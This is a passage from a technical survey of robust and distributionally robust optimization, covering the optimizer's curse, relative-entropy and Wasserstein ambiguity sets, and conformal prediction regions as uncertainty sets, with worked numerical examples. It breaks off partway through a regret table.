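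This improvement comes partly from using a higher threshold. The test matrices include artificial normal noise, and the two percentages are consistent with that noise only if the threshold is 1.56 for the nominal portfolio and about 3.9 for the robust one. If the threshold were 3.9 for both, the nominal portfolio would exceed it about 24 percent of the time, so spreading the money does reduce large overruns. At 1.56, the robust portfolio would exceed the threshold about 48 percent of the time, slightly more often than the nominal one. Without the added noise, the nominal portfolio had about half the robust one's variance in 2023 and 2024.

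In an example from mathematical ecology, robustness worsened the nominal objective by much less, 2.2 percent. The robust solution exceeded its threshold in 7.3 percent of new cases. The nominal solution has no slack, so the symmetric noise in this test would push it over its own threshold half the time.

Problems with these chance constraints can also take a long time to solve, because the software needs a yes-or-no variable for each sampled case to record whether the plan may violate the constraint in that case. With 20 shares, Bomze and colleagues needed an average of 2.3 seconds when the loss was convex and 55 minutes when it wasn't. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for electric-vehicle charging stations, with targets of 95, 97 and 99 percent. Allowing for more uncertainty in the means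 and covariances let more solutions reach their targets on new data, but it raised the objective by 1.5 to 5 percent and the running time from minutes to hours.

A single ambiguity set for all conditions can also hide large differences in risk. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) compares one fixed plan with plans adapted to information available beforehand. With 50 records and a radius of 0.02, the fixed plan cost 903.9, and its risk of a violation ranged from 3.7 percent under the most favourable conditions tested to 47.4 percent under the least favourable. The adapted plans cost between 912.9 and 1,080.9, and their highest risk was 12.5 percent. With 100 records and the same radius, the highest risk was 25.6 percent for the fixed plan and 3.9 percent for the adapted plans.

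## Out-of-sample disappointment and the case for distributional robustness, 2006 to 2026

A decision usually looks better on the data used to choose it than it turns out to be, as Bomze and colleagues found with small radii. Smith and Winkler (2006) explained one cause of this gap in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an investor compares three projects, each with a true value of 10, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The largest of three such errors averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the chosen project's estimate averages about 10.85, while its true value is 10. With ten equal projects, the average gap is 1.54.

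The gap shrinks when one option is clearly better. With two projects worth 10 and 13, the winner's estimate is only 0.06 too high on average, compared with 0.56 for two equal projects.

When estimates are unbiased, the winning option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, so its average is at least the best option's true value, which no winner's true value can exceed.

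The same selection happens with constraints. Suppose three heaters have the same true power draw per unit of output, and the estimates of that draw have independent errors that are symmetric around zero. The operator picks the heater with the lowest estimate and runs it up to the apparent limit. If the operator had picked the heater before seeing the estimates, the chance of an overrun would be one in two, because the plan leaves no slack. Picking the lowest estimate raises the chance to seven in eight, because the plan then stays within the limit only if all three estimates were too high.

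An error in the objective can also count as a constraint violation, because the objective can be rewritten as a constraint with no slack at the optimum. The decision violates that constraint if its true objective value is worse than predicted.

Smith and Winkler recommended combining the estimates with prior information by Bayesian methods, which pull extreme estimates back toward what seemed plausible beforehand. If the prior is right, the average gap between predicted and actual results disappears. Distributionally robust optimization instead raises the predicted cost of every decision by an amount that depends on the decision and the data, and it doesn't need a prior.

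### The least conservative prediction

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, looked for the best way to raise those predictions. They assumed that the uncertain quantity takes one of d known values and that the decision maker has T independent observations of it. Let P be the true distribution, P̂ the observed frequencies and c(x, P) the true expected cost of decision x.

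A predictor is any continuous function ĉ(x, P̂) that estimates this cost from the data. The matching prescriptor selects the decision x̂ with the lowest predicted cost. Out-of-sample disappointment is the event that the true expected cost exceeds the prediction, and its probability is

Pr[c(x̂, P) > ĉ(x̂, P̂)].

The simplest predictor is the average cost in the sample. For a fixed decision, the average's probability of disappointment generally approaches one half as T grows, because it is about equally likely to be too high or too low. More data make the errors smaller but no less frequent, as with the heaters that had no slack.

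Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as exp(−rT), apart from factors that change more slowly than an exponential. Here T is the number of observations, and the decision maker chooses the rate r. If r is 0.04, the exponential equals 1.8 percent at 100 observations and 0.03 percent at 200. The requirement must hold for every possible distribution P, since nobody knows which one is true.

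A predictor could meet this requirement by always giving an enormous cost, so the goal is to find the lowest predictions that meet it. One might expect a tradeoff in which one rule gives lower predictions for some data and another rule for other data. Van Parys and colleagues prove that a single rule is the lowest for all data and all decisions:

ĉᵣ(x, P̂) = the maximum of c(x, P) over all P with D(P̂‖P) ≤ r.

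Here ĉᵣ is the worst expected cost over a relative-entropy ball around the data whose radius is the required rate r. The requirement doesn't involve sets of distributions, so the theorem is an argument for distributional robustness that doesn't assume it. Decisions that minimize ĉᵣ are optimal in the same sense.

### How Sanov's theorem produces the ball

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which says how quickly misleading samples become rare. A particular sequence of T observations with frequencies p̂ᵢ has probability exp(T Σ p̂ᵢ ln pᵢ). At most exp(−T Σ p̂ᵢ ln p̂ᵢ) sequences have those frequencies. Multiplying these numbers gives

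Pr(the observed frequencies are P̂) ≤ exp(−T D(P̂‖P)).

With T observations and d values, there are at most (T + 1)ᵈ possible lists of frequencies. The probability that D(P̂‖P) exceeds r is therefore at most (T + 1)ᵈ exp(−rT).

Whenever D(P̂‖P) is at most r, the true distribution is in the ball, and ĉᵣ is at least the true cost of each decision. This includes the decision that looks best, so searching through many decisions can't cause disappointment in that case. The bound on the probability of disappointment is the same for the optimized decision as for one fixed in advance.

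To see why no rule can give lower predictions, suppose another rule predicts less than ĉᵣ for some decision and some frequencies P̂₀. Then there is a distribution P₂, with D(P̂₀‖P₂) = r₂ < r, under which the decision costs more than the other rule predicts. Because predictors are continuous, the rule's prediction is also too low for frequencies close to P̂₀. Under P₂, the probability of such frequencies falls no faster than about exp(−r₂T), which is slower than the requirement allows.

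The order of the arguments matters because relative entropy isn't symmetric. Suppose the building that drew 50 kW on 90 recorded days and 60 kW on the other 10 could also draw 150 kW. The ball D(P̂‖P) ≤ 0.04 includes distributions that give a 150 kW day a probability of up to 1 − exp(−0.04), or 3.9 percent. The probability that an event this likely never occurs in 100 days is exp(−4), or 1.8 percent, which equals exp(−rT).

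Many earlier studies used the reverse ball, D(P‖P̂) ≤ r, which excludes every distribution in which an unrecorded value can occur. If the cost is the number of kilowatts above 100, the reverse ball gives an expected overload of zero, and the other ball gives 1.96 kW. Suppose a 150 kW day has a probability of 1 percent, so the true expected overload is 0.5 kW. In 37 percent of samples of 100 days, no such day appears and the reverse ball leads to disappointment. That probability falls only as exp(−0.01T), which is slower than the required rate of 0.04.

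### What "optimal" does not mean

The theorem describes how fast disappointment falls in large samples, but the bound for a finite sample can be weak. Suppose 10 of 1,000 heater batches were faulty, and the cost is 1 for a faulty batch and 0 otherwise. To keep (T + 1)ᵈ exp(−rT) at 5 percent, r must be 0.0168, and the predicted fault rate is then 4.0 percent, four times the observed rate. With only two outcomes, a standard argument removes the factor (T + 1)ᵈ, so an r of 0.0030 is enough and the prediction falls to 2.0 percent. With ten possible values and r = 0.01, the general bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about 9,100 observations.

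Van Parys and colleagues also derive what the protection costs. If every possible value has appeared in the data and r is small,

ĉᵣ ≈ average cost in the sample + √(2r) × standard deviation of the cost in the sample.

Doubling the margin therefore quadruples the rate. With a fixed r, the margin doesn't disappear as data accumulate, so the prediction can stay too high forever. The approximation can also be far too low when a possible value hasn't appeared in the data. For the building's expected load at r = 0.04, the approximation gives 51.8 kW and the exact worst case is 54.9 kW, because the latter allows for days at 150 kW.

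"Optimal" refers to the predicted cost, and the decision with the lowest acceptable prediction may not have the lowest true cost. Adding the same constant to every prediction reduces disappointment without changing the decision. A decision maker who cares only about average performance might therefore prefer a rule that often disappoints. Disappointment also concerns only the expected cost, so to control how often a fixed plan breaks a hard limit, one can set the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, as with the faulty batches.

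### Dependent data and uncertain sources

Sanov's theorem assumes independent observations. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, extended the result to other processes. They summarize the data in a statistic, such as a mean or a table of frequencies, and assume that misleading values become exponentially rare as the sample grows. A rate function I(s, θ) gives how fast the probability of seeing a value near s falls when the true parameter is θ. The optimal prediction is the worst cost over all θ for which I(s, θ) is at most r.

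The process that generates the data therefore determines the shape of the set. For independent normal readings with unknown mean θ, known standard deviation σ and sample mean m, the rate function is (m − θ)²/(2σ²), so the set contains every mean within σ√(2r) of m. With several uncertain numbers, the set becomes an ellipsoid. Sutter and colleagues show that the result doesn't require a convex cost function. They also give conditions under which reducing the data to a statistic loses no useful information.

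Their examples include Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A machine that is either working or faulty might stay in its current state each hour with probability 0.99. In the long run it would be faulty half the time, but if it started in the working state, it would have a 37 percent chance of showing no fault for 100 hours. A method that assumed the hours were independent would assign almost no probability to such a record for a machine that is faulty half the time.

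In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021), Li, Sutter and Kuhn count transitions between states instead of states alone. For each current state, they compute the relative entropy between the observed and hypothetical probabilities of the next state, then average the results, weighted by how often each current state occurred. For the 100 fault-free hours, this conditional relative entropy is −ln 0.99, or 0.01, while the ordinary relative entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. A ball of radius 0.04 therefore contains the machine's true probabilities under the first measure but not under the second.

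This guarantee needs only one sequence of observations. Li and colleagues also prove that predictions converge to the true cost if the radius shrinks to zero but never falls below d/T, where d is the number of states. The worst case is hard to compute because the set isn't convex and the search involves about d² unknowns. Their algorithm finds a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, but a worse distribution may exist elsewhere. If the algorithm misses it, the prediction is lower than the theorem requires and the guarantee no longer applies.

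Even a long record can mislead if it comes from sources that differ from the one that matters. Salač, Kupper and Sutter (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making*, allow the sampling distribution to vary within a distance R of a target distribution. They replace the rate function at θ with its smallest value over all parameters within R of θ. For normal readings, this increases the half-width of the set from σ√(2r) to R + σ√(2r), or from 0.02 to 0.07 when σ = 0.1, r = 0.02 and R = 0.05. More data can justify a smaller r but don't reduce R, which has to be set from knowledge of how much the sources differ.

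Salač and colleagues also replace cost with regret, the extra cost compared with the best decision for the true distribution. Suppose plan A costs 5 under one distribution and 20 under another, while plan B costs 12 and 19. Plan B has the lower worst cost, but its regret can reach 7, while plan A's is at most 1. Changing how their criterion penalizes regret above a stated bound produces a range of rules between the sample average and the fully robust rule, which lets decision makers trade protection in small samples against convergence to the best decision in large ones.

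### How much robustness to use

The theorem does not specify r, so the decision maker must choose it. If we ignore the slowly changing factors, r must be about ln(1/β)/T for a disappointment probability of β with T observations. A more common approach is to choose a radius large enough that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. This prevents disappointment whenever the ball contains the true distribution, but the radius can be much larger than necessary.

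The problem is severe for Wasserstein balls in many dimensions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set the radius with a general bound on the distance between a sample and its source. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making*, notes that this radius shrinks like N^(−1/m) for N observations of m uncertain numbers, when m is at least 2. Halving the radius therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data when m is 10 and 34 million times as much when m is 25. According to Salač and colleagues, most studies instead use cross-validation, which tests different sizes on held-out data. This often works well but has no rigorous guarantee.

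Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, examined what a small amount of robustness does to performance on new data. For a reward f(x, Y) that is concave in the decision, they choose x to maximize

the minimum over Q of { E_Q[f(x, Y)] + (1/δ) D(Q‖P̂) }.

The second term penalizes distributions that are far from the data. At δ = 0, the rule reduces to maximizing the sample average, and a larger δ gives more protection. For small δ, the worst-case reward is approximately the sample mean minus δ/2 times the sample variance. (Their theory covers other measures of distance too, with a different constant.)

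This changes the variance more than the mean. Suppose the reward has mean 2x − x² and variance x². The mean is highest at x = 1, where both equal 1. Lowering x to 0.9 reduces the mean by 1 percent and the variance by 19 percent. The mean is flat at its maximum, so a small step of size δ reduces it by an amount proportional to δ². The variance generally isn't flat there, so it falls in proportion to δ. Gotoh and colleagues prove that this pattern holds on new data for smooth, strictly concave rewards. With n observations, the mean also changes by an amount proportional to δ/n, which can be positive or negative.

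In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, fitted to 569 cases, setting the robustness parameter δ to 0.2 improved the estimated average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts, by 1.1 percent and reduced its variance by 33 percent. At δ = 0.4, the average was about the same as without robustness and the variance was almost 40 percent lower.

Their other main example divided money among ten industry portfolios, using only 50 monthly returns. Any amount of robustness lowered the average utility, so choosing δ by average utility alone would have meant choosing no robustness. At δ = 3, the estimated variance fell by 42 percent and the average utility by 0.07 percent. The 0.07 percent understates the loss, because the utility of a return R is −exp(−R), which is close to −1 in any ordinary month. If returns are written as fractions, the loss is equivalent to about 0.07 percentage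 points of return a month, or 0.8 a year.

To choose δ, Gotoh and colleagues estimate a robust mean-variance frontier, a curve that shows the mean and variance of the reward for each δ. They use the bootstrap to create many resampled data sets, solve the robust problem on each for a range of δ, evaluate every solution on the original data and combine the results. In a simulated inventory problem, the estimated curve was closer in shape to the true curve with 50 observations than with 10.

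For the portfolios, the curve suggested a δ between 2 and 5. The usual confidence levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent corresponded to values of 55, 58 and 63, all at the very cautious end of the curve. In three later 50-month periods, these values gave low variance but substantially lower average utility. An uncertainty set chosen by confidence level has to cover the whole joint distribution of ten returns, although the investor needs protection only against errors that affect the chosen portfolio, so even the 90 percent level is no guide to a sensible compromise between variance and average utility.

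The frontier shows average tradeoffs but does not bound the probability of disappointment, and its theory applies only to small δ. It is better suited to an investor who can accept some bad months than to an operator who must stay within a hard limit.

### Learning the center and the radius

Guo centers the Wasserstein ball on a statistical model's forecast instead of the recorded data, and uses a second model to predict the required radius. The guarantee against disappointment still holds if the ball contains the true distribution often enough. Guo checks this by comparing predicted and required radii on held-out problems and adds a correction, a procedure known as split-conformal calibration.

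The largest test used 25,000 simulated inventory problems with five types of demand and between 20 and 500 observations. Each unsold unit cost 1 and each missed sale cost 4. The target was for 95 percent of the balls to contain the true distribution.

| Center and radius | Balls containing the true distribution | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0.68 |
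| Forecast, learned radius | 95.6% | 9.98 | 1.22 |
| Forecast, learned and calibrated radius | 95.5% | 9.96 | 1.22 |
| Forecast, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 1.22 |

The learned radius reached the target without calibration, so the correction added little here. The calibrated method's success rate ranged from 84.4 to 98.3 percent, depending on the type of demand and the sample size.

All three forecast-based methods have the same regret because the radius does not affect the order. When demand can take any value, the worst-case expected cost equals the average cost under the center distribution plus 4 times the radius, whatever the order. The calibrated radius adds about 40 to the predicted cost, and the fixed radius adds about 106. The three methods have higher regret than the bootstrap method only because the forecasts led to worse orders than the recorded data did.

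In a second test, coverage was a much stricter requirement than avoiding disappointment. Guo simulated 4,000 investment problems with five assets and 25 observations each. By an approximate measure of distance, the bootstrap balls never contained the true distribution, while the calibrated balls contained it 95.3 percent of the time. Yet neither method ever predicted too low a cost, and their average regret was almost identical. The coverage figures are rough, since about a third of the distance calculations behind the learned radii didn't meet the convergence standard. The regret figures don't depend on that measurement, and they give no reason to prefer the larger calibrated balls in this problem.

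Learned centers did worst when conditions changed. Guo trained a neural network to forecast the distribution from current conditions, then calibrated the radius of a ball around the forecast. These balls contained the true distribution, again by an approximate measure, in 94.7 percent of cases when new conditions were within the range of the training data. The figure fell to 76.2 percent for conditions above that range and to 19.4 percent when the forecasting model had the wrong form. Balls centered on the recorded data ignored current conditions but did better overall, at 88.8 percent compared with 70.3 percent for the learned centers, and had lower regret.

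Adjusting the radius over time helped more. In a simulation of 1,500 steps with abrupt and gradual changes, a fixed calibration covered 59.3 percent of the steps, while a method that adjusted the radius as results came in covered 94.9 percent, although it took 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change.

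## Conformal prediction regions as uncertainty sets, 2021 to 2026

Guo's calibration step comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a forecasting model's past errors to build a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and works with any forecasting model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. In *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Johnstone and Cox (2021) trace the method to work by Gammerman and colleagues in 1998 and propose using its regions as uncertainty sets.

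### From held-out errors to a region

Suppose a building manager wants to predict tomorrow's peak load y from the weather forecast x. The usual version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the records into a training set and a calibration set, and train a predictor f̂ on the training set alone.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly the outcome y fits the prediction for x. A common choice is |y − f̂(x)|.
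3. Compute the scores of the n calibration cases and take the kth smallest as the cut-off q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and 1 − α is the required coverage.
4. For a new x, form the region C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

With 99 calibration cases and 95 percent coverage, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 6 kW and the prediction for tomorrow is 80 kW, the region runs from 74 to 86 kW. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, k is larger than n, and the region has to contain every possible outcome.

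The proof of coverage assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Because the training data alone determine the score function, the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th.

If the new score ranks 95th or lower, at most 94 calibration scores are below it, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest and the region contains the new outcome. If it ranks 96th or higher, at least 95 are below it and the outcome falls outside. Coverage is therefore exactly 95 percent without ties, and ties can only raise it. A poor predictor has the same coverage as a good one, but its larger errors make the region larger.

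The 95 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, about one in 40 calibration sets of 99 cases gives a region whose true coverage is below 90 percent. The conformal guarantee combines the risk of an unlucky calibration set and the risk that a new case falls outside the region into one number, whereas the scenario approach has a separate probability β for an unlucky sample.

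### From coverage to a robust decision

As with any uncertainty set, a decision z that satisfies a constraint for every outcome in the region also satisfies it for the true outcome with probability at least 95 percent. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) states this result for several constraints at once and for any method of choosing the decision before the outcome is known.

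This guarantee covers every robust decision at once, so the optimizer's curse doesn't weaken it. The true violation rate may be well below 5 percent, since a decision can satisfy the constraint even when the outcome lies outside the region.

### Coverage on average and in the case at hand

A region can have 95 percent coverage overall and much less on the days that matter most. Suppose a tenth of days are cold, and the region contains the true load on 99 percent of mild days but only 59 percent of cold ones. Its average coverage is still 95 percent, but a plan that leaves no spare capacity on cold days could exceed its limit on up to 41 percent of them.

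Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Foygel Barber and colleagues that no useful method can guarantee the stated coverage for every individual x without assumptions about the distribution. One alternative is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current one. If the distribution of scores changes smoothly with x, coverage at each x approaches the target as data accumulate. But convergence is slow when x contains many numbers. Under the weakest smoothness condition with a simple rate, halving the error takes roughly 8 times as much data when x is a single number and 4,000 times as much when it has ten.

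### What breaks the guarantee

Choosing the score using the calibration data makes the new case different from the calibration cases. In an extreme example, the score could equal 0 for the 99 recorded outcomes and 1 for everything else. The cut-off would then be 0, the region would contain only the recorded outcomes, and a new continuous outcome would almost never fall inside it.

Chen and colleagues, who fit polyhedral regions to data, bound the loss of coverage in less extreme cases. They swap the new case with each calibration case in turn and measure how much the joint distribution of the scores changes, using the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Coverage falls by no more than the average of these distances, which are zero if the score doesn't depend on the calibration data. The simplest remedy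 is to choose the score on one set of data and compute the final cut-off on another.

A change in conditions also breaks exchangeability. If the new case comes from a distribution at total variation distance δ from the old one, coverage falls by at most δ, because this distance bounds the change in the probability of any event, including falling inside a given region. At a distance of 0.1, a 95 percent region still has at least 85 percent coverage, but the calibration data contain no information about the size of a future change.

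A decision can cause such a change. For example, the operator of a large battery might predict electricity prices from days when the battery was idle, but charging it then raises those prices. More records of idle days would not correct the prediction.

### Ellipsoids, unions of balls and learned convex sets

Exchangeability guarantees coverage for any score fixed in advance, so researchers have mostly competed over the shape of the region. Johnstone and Cox used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures an error relative to the usual spread and correlation of errors:

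s(u) = √[(u − û)′Σ⁻¹(u − û)].

Here û is the prediction and Σ is the estimated covariance matrix. The region is an ellipsoid, so the robust problem stays easy to solve. The traditional formula for its radius is correct only for normal errors and large samples. Johnstone and Cox replaced this radius with the conformal cut-off. They also considered full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate outcome instead of holding data back. This takes far more computation, and the resulting regions may not be convex.

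Johnstone and Cox tested the ellipsoids on a problem that divides one unit among two or ten options with uncertain costs, using between 100 and 2,500 records. The conformal radius gave coverage much closer to the target than the traditional radius did, for both normal and heavy-tailed costs, but it did not lead to better decisions. On new data, the high-cost outcomes were about as bad with either radius, and when the costs were independent, ignoring uncertainty gave better results than both. Johnstone and Cox note that the comparison may be unfair because the traditional sets fell short of their stated coverage. The test had no uncertain constraints, and neither do most of the later experiments on conformal sets.

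An ellipsoid fits poorly when outcomes form separate clusters, as when a storm might pass north or south of a city and delay one group of roads or the other. In *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023) draw K possible outcomes from a generative model, which produces random samples instead of a single prediction. The score is the distance from the true outcome to the nearest sample, so the region is a union of K balls whose radius is the cut-off.

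The region isn't convex, but the robust problem can still be easy. The worst case over the union is the largest of the worst cases over the individual balls. For a linear cost c′w and ordinary distance, it equals

the largest of ĉ₁′w, …, ĉ_K′w, plus q‖w‖,

where ĉ₁, …, ĉ_K are the generated examples. This expression is convex in the decision w. Patel and colleagues choose K by increasing it until the region stops shrinking, and they estimate the region's size on data that they don't use for the cut-off.

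They also prove that, whenever the region contains the true outcome, the robust cost exceeds the best cost in hindsight by at most L times the region's diameter, where L is the most that the cost can change per unit of distance. The union of two small balls far apart has a large diameter, so this bound doesn't improve when the region leaves out the space between them. For a linear cost, the worst case over the union is also the same as over the smallest convex set that contains it, so the benefit has to come from a smaller radius.

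*End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to learn the region's shape. The network's output s(x, y) is convex in y, so the region is always convex, but its shape can change with x. The network is trained on the cost of the resulting decisions instead of the accuracy of the predictions. Each training step splits a batch of cases into two halves, computes the cut-off from one half, solves the robust problem for each case in the other, and adjusts the network to lower the costs those decisions actually incur. After training, a final cut-off computed from fresh data provides the coverage guarantee.

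An error in the predicted 3 a.m. price may not matter to a battery operator who would never trade then, so this kind of training lets the network predict that price less precisely. Yeh and colleagues report consistent improvements over methods that train the predictor separately, both for trading electricity with a battery and for choosing an investment portfolio.

### Learned polyhedral sets

Chen and colleagues learn a simpler shape, with flat faces. If e = y − f̂(x) is the prediction error, their score is

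s(x, y) = the largest of w₁′e + b₁, …, w_K′e + b_K,

and each of the K terms gives one face of the region. The software chooses the directions wₖ and offsets bₖ that minimize the average worst-case cost on one set of data, then computes the final cut-off on another. The result guarantees coverage, and with it an upper limit on cost that holds with the same probability.

The method was tested at 90 percent coverage. One simulated task was to divide one unit between two actions with uncertain costs. Another was to divide a budget between controlling heating and cooling, using data on 768 building designs. The guaranteed cost is the worst-case cost over the region, averaged over test cases. Regret is measured against the best decision in hindsight.

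| Region | Guaranteed cost, simulated | Regret, simulated | Guaranteed cost, buildings | Regret, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, one cut-off | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
| Box, separate cut-offs | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.279 | 0.047 |
| Ball | 0.178 | 0.034 | 0.339 | 0.076 |
| Union of balls | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Convex set learned by a network | 0.146 | 0.034 | 0.360 | 0.044 |
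| Learned polyhedron | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

All the methods covered between 89 and 92 percent of test cases. The learned polyhedron had the lowest guaranteed cost in both tasks, although its lead over the union of balls in the simulated task was small relative to the variation between runs. The plain box led to better decisions, with less than half the regret in the simulated task and about a third less in the building task. It also took less than a hundredth of a second to build, while the polyhedron took an average of 14 minutes in the building task.

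A polyhedron with 90 percent coverage leaves out 10 percent of outcomes. The software can select which ones, and it lowers the guaranteed cost most by leaving out those with the highest cost. This is a safety concern because the guarantee places no limit on the cost of the excluded outcomes.

A region's size was also a poor guide to its usefulness. For the buildings, the polyhedron had more than twice the area of the union of balls but a lower guaranteed cost.

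Skipping the final calibration did little harm in the main tests. Coverage was about 90.6 percent in three simulated tasks and 89.4 percent for the buildings. The region had only four faces, so it was unlikely to overfit 300 or even 160 cases. But coverage fell below the target in a test with four uncertain numbers instead of two.

### How the score affects the price of robustness

Zhao and colleagues derive a bound on what a conformal region costs. Let V be the worst-case cost of the robust decision and V* the cost of the best decision in hindsight, z*. For convex problems that satisfy a standard duality condition, and for scores that behave like distances, they prove that

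0 ≤ V − V* ≤ 2q(L₀ + λ₁L₁ + … + λ_mL_m)

whenever the region contains the true outcome. L₀ is the most that the cost of z* can change per unit of score, and Lᵢ is the same for the left-hand side of constraint i. The multiplier λᵢ is the rate at which V would fall if someone relaxed the limit in constraint i.

When only one constraint is uncertain, the bound follows from relaxing that constraint. Every outcome in the region is within q of the prediction, so any two are within 2q of each other. The decision z* satisfies the constraint at the true outcome, so it exceeds the limit by at most 2qL₁ anywhere in the region. Relaxing the limit by that amount would make z* a robust decision, so the relaxed problem has an optimal value of at most V*. In a convex problem, each further unit of relaxation lowers V by no more than the first, so the full relaxation lowers V by at most 2qL₁λ₁. V therefore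 exceeds V* by at most 2qL₁λ₁.

In the heater example, the total output depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose the coefficient errors are independent and uniform, and there are enough calibration cases to estimate the cut-off accurately. If the score is the largest error in any coefficient, the region is the earlier box that contains all twenty-five coefficients with 95 percent probability, and the total output is again 83.4. If all the heaters run at the same output, the score can instead be the error in the sum of the coefficients, which gives a cut-off of 1.13 and a total output of 95.7.

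If every coefficient is 1, the best output in hindsight is 100. The losses are 16.6 and 4.3, and the bounds are 33.3 and 8.7. The bounds are about twice the losses because they cover the case where the true outcome is at the edge of the region opposite the worst case. In this example, the true outcome is at the center.

The score based on the sum also adapts to dependence between the errors, even if nobody knows about the dependence in advance. If all the heaters shared one error, the errors in the sum would be larger in the calibration cases, so the cut-off would rise to 4.75 and the output would fall to 84.0. However, this score suits only plans that run every heater at the same output. For a plan that uses a single heater, the region puts almost no limit on that heater's coefficient, because errors in the other 24 could offset it.

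Zhao and colleagues tested plans on a fractional knapsack problem, predicting the uncertain item values from context. At 95 percent coverage, the plans based on a box-shaped uncertainty set and on a set that limits the sum of absolute errors earned an average of 1,310, and the plan based on an ellipsoid earned 1,291. The plan that relied on the prediction alone earned 1,311. Two robust methods that grouped similar past cases earned 1,002 and 663, and their sets covered only 89 and 81 percent of outcomes.

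The larger test used data from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. A neural network predicted seven days of demand for individual products at individual stores, and a robust model set the orders. At 90 percent coverage, the best conformal plan cost 7.7 percent less than ordering by the forecast alone and 20.4 percent less than a robust method based on similar past cases. Using the sum of absolute errors as the score gave the lowest cost at every coverage level. Adding a second network to predict the size of the errors brought no consistent benefit.

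The savings may be smaller in practice. Zhao and colleagues multiplied actual demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised it by 10 percent on average and so favored plans that ordered extra stock. They also calibrated the regions on demand at other stores during the same week. A manager placing orders for that week wouldn't have those figures yet, so the test doesn't show whether coverage would hold from one week to the next.

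The same paper offers an alternative for managers who think in terms of budgets instead of probabilities. The manager chooses an acceptable cost τ, and the software looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

cost(z, y) − τ ≤ k × s(x, y) for every possible outcome y.

With a cut-off q for 95 percent coverage, the cost is then at most τ + kq with probability at least 95 percent. For problems with an uncertain objective and suitable convexity, Zhao and colleagues show that this gives the same decisions as a robust problem with a matching radius. The number k is the rate at which the guaranteed cost rises with the radius. Extra coverage raises the cut-off, and therefore the guaranteed cost, more where scores are sparse. For a normal error, going from 90 to 94 percent coverage raises the cut-off by 0.24 standard deviations, while going from 95 to 99 percent raises it by 0.62.

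### Calibrating on regret instead of prediction error

A large prediction error may not affect a decision. Suppose a buyer expects supplier A to charge 10 and supplier B to charge 11, so it chooses A. If the prices turn out to be 30 and 31, both predictions were off by 20, but A was still the right choice. If they turn out to be 12 and 9, both predictions were off by only 2, but the buyer has overpaid by 3.

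*Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) therefore calibrates on regret. The score is the regret of the predicted best decision, so the cut-off is an upper limit on that regret with the stated probability. But the resulting region is useless for finding a better decision. Suppose the predicted best decision is to buy from A, and the cut-off is 4. The region then contains every pair of prices at which A costs at most 4 more than B, with no limit on how much more B can cost than A. Buying even a small share from B has unlimited worst-case regret, so the robust choice is always A.

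They replace regret with a score called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret. For a linear cost c′z with prediction ĉ, it equals

the maximum over z of (c − 2ĉ)′z, minus (c − 2ĉ)′z*(c),

where z*(c) is the best decision for the true costs c. In the example, the predicted difference between the suppliers is 1. If B turns out to be cheaper by r, the score is r + 2. If A turns out to be cheaper by r, the score is r − 2, or zero if that is negative. A cut-off of 4 therefore allows B to be up to 2 cheaper and A to be up to 6 cheaper.

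The worst-case regret is now 2 for buying everything from A and 6 for buying everything from B. Buying three quarters from A and one quarter from B lowers it to 1.5, since the regret is at most 0.75 × 2 if B is cheaper and 0.25 × 6 if A is cheaper. Zhao and colleagues prove that the actual regret stays within this worst-case value with at least the stated probability. If the cut-off were 2 or less, B would not be cheaper than A anywhere in the region, so buying everything from A would have a worst-case regret of zero.

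In problems with many possible decisions, the region has a separate piece for each corner of the feasible set that could be best. A piece is empty unless the corner's predicted cost is within half the cut-off of the lowest predicted cost. In a fractional knapsack problem with 20 items, the feasible set had an average of 1.16 million corners, but only about 45 had a piece the software needed to consider.

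The table gives the regret in that problem at 90 percent coverage.

| Method | Mean regret | 95th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 7.6 | 38.7 | 60.6 |
| Regret-based region, any decision | 11.1 | 35.1 | 52.6 |
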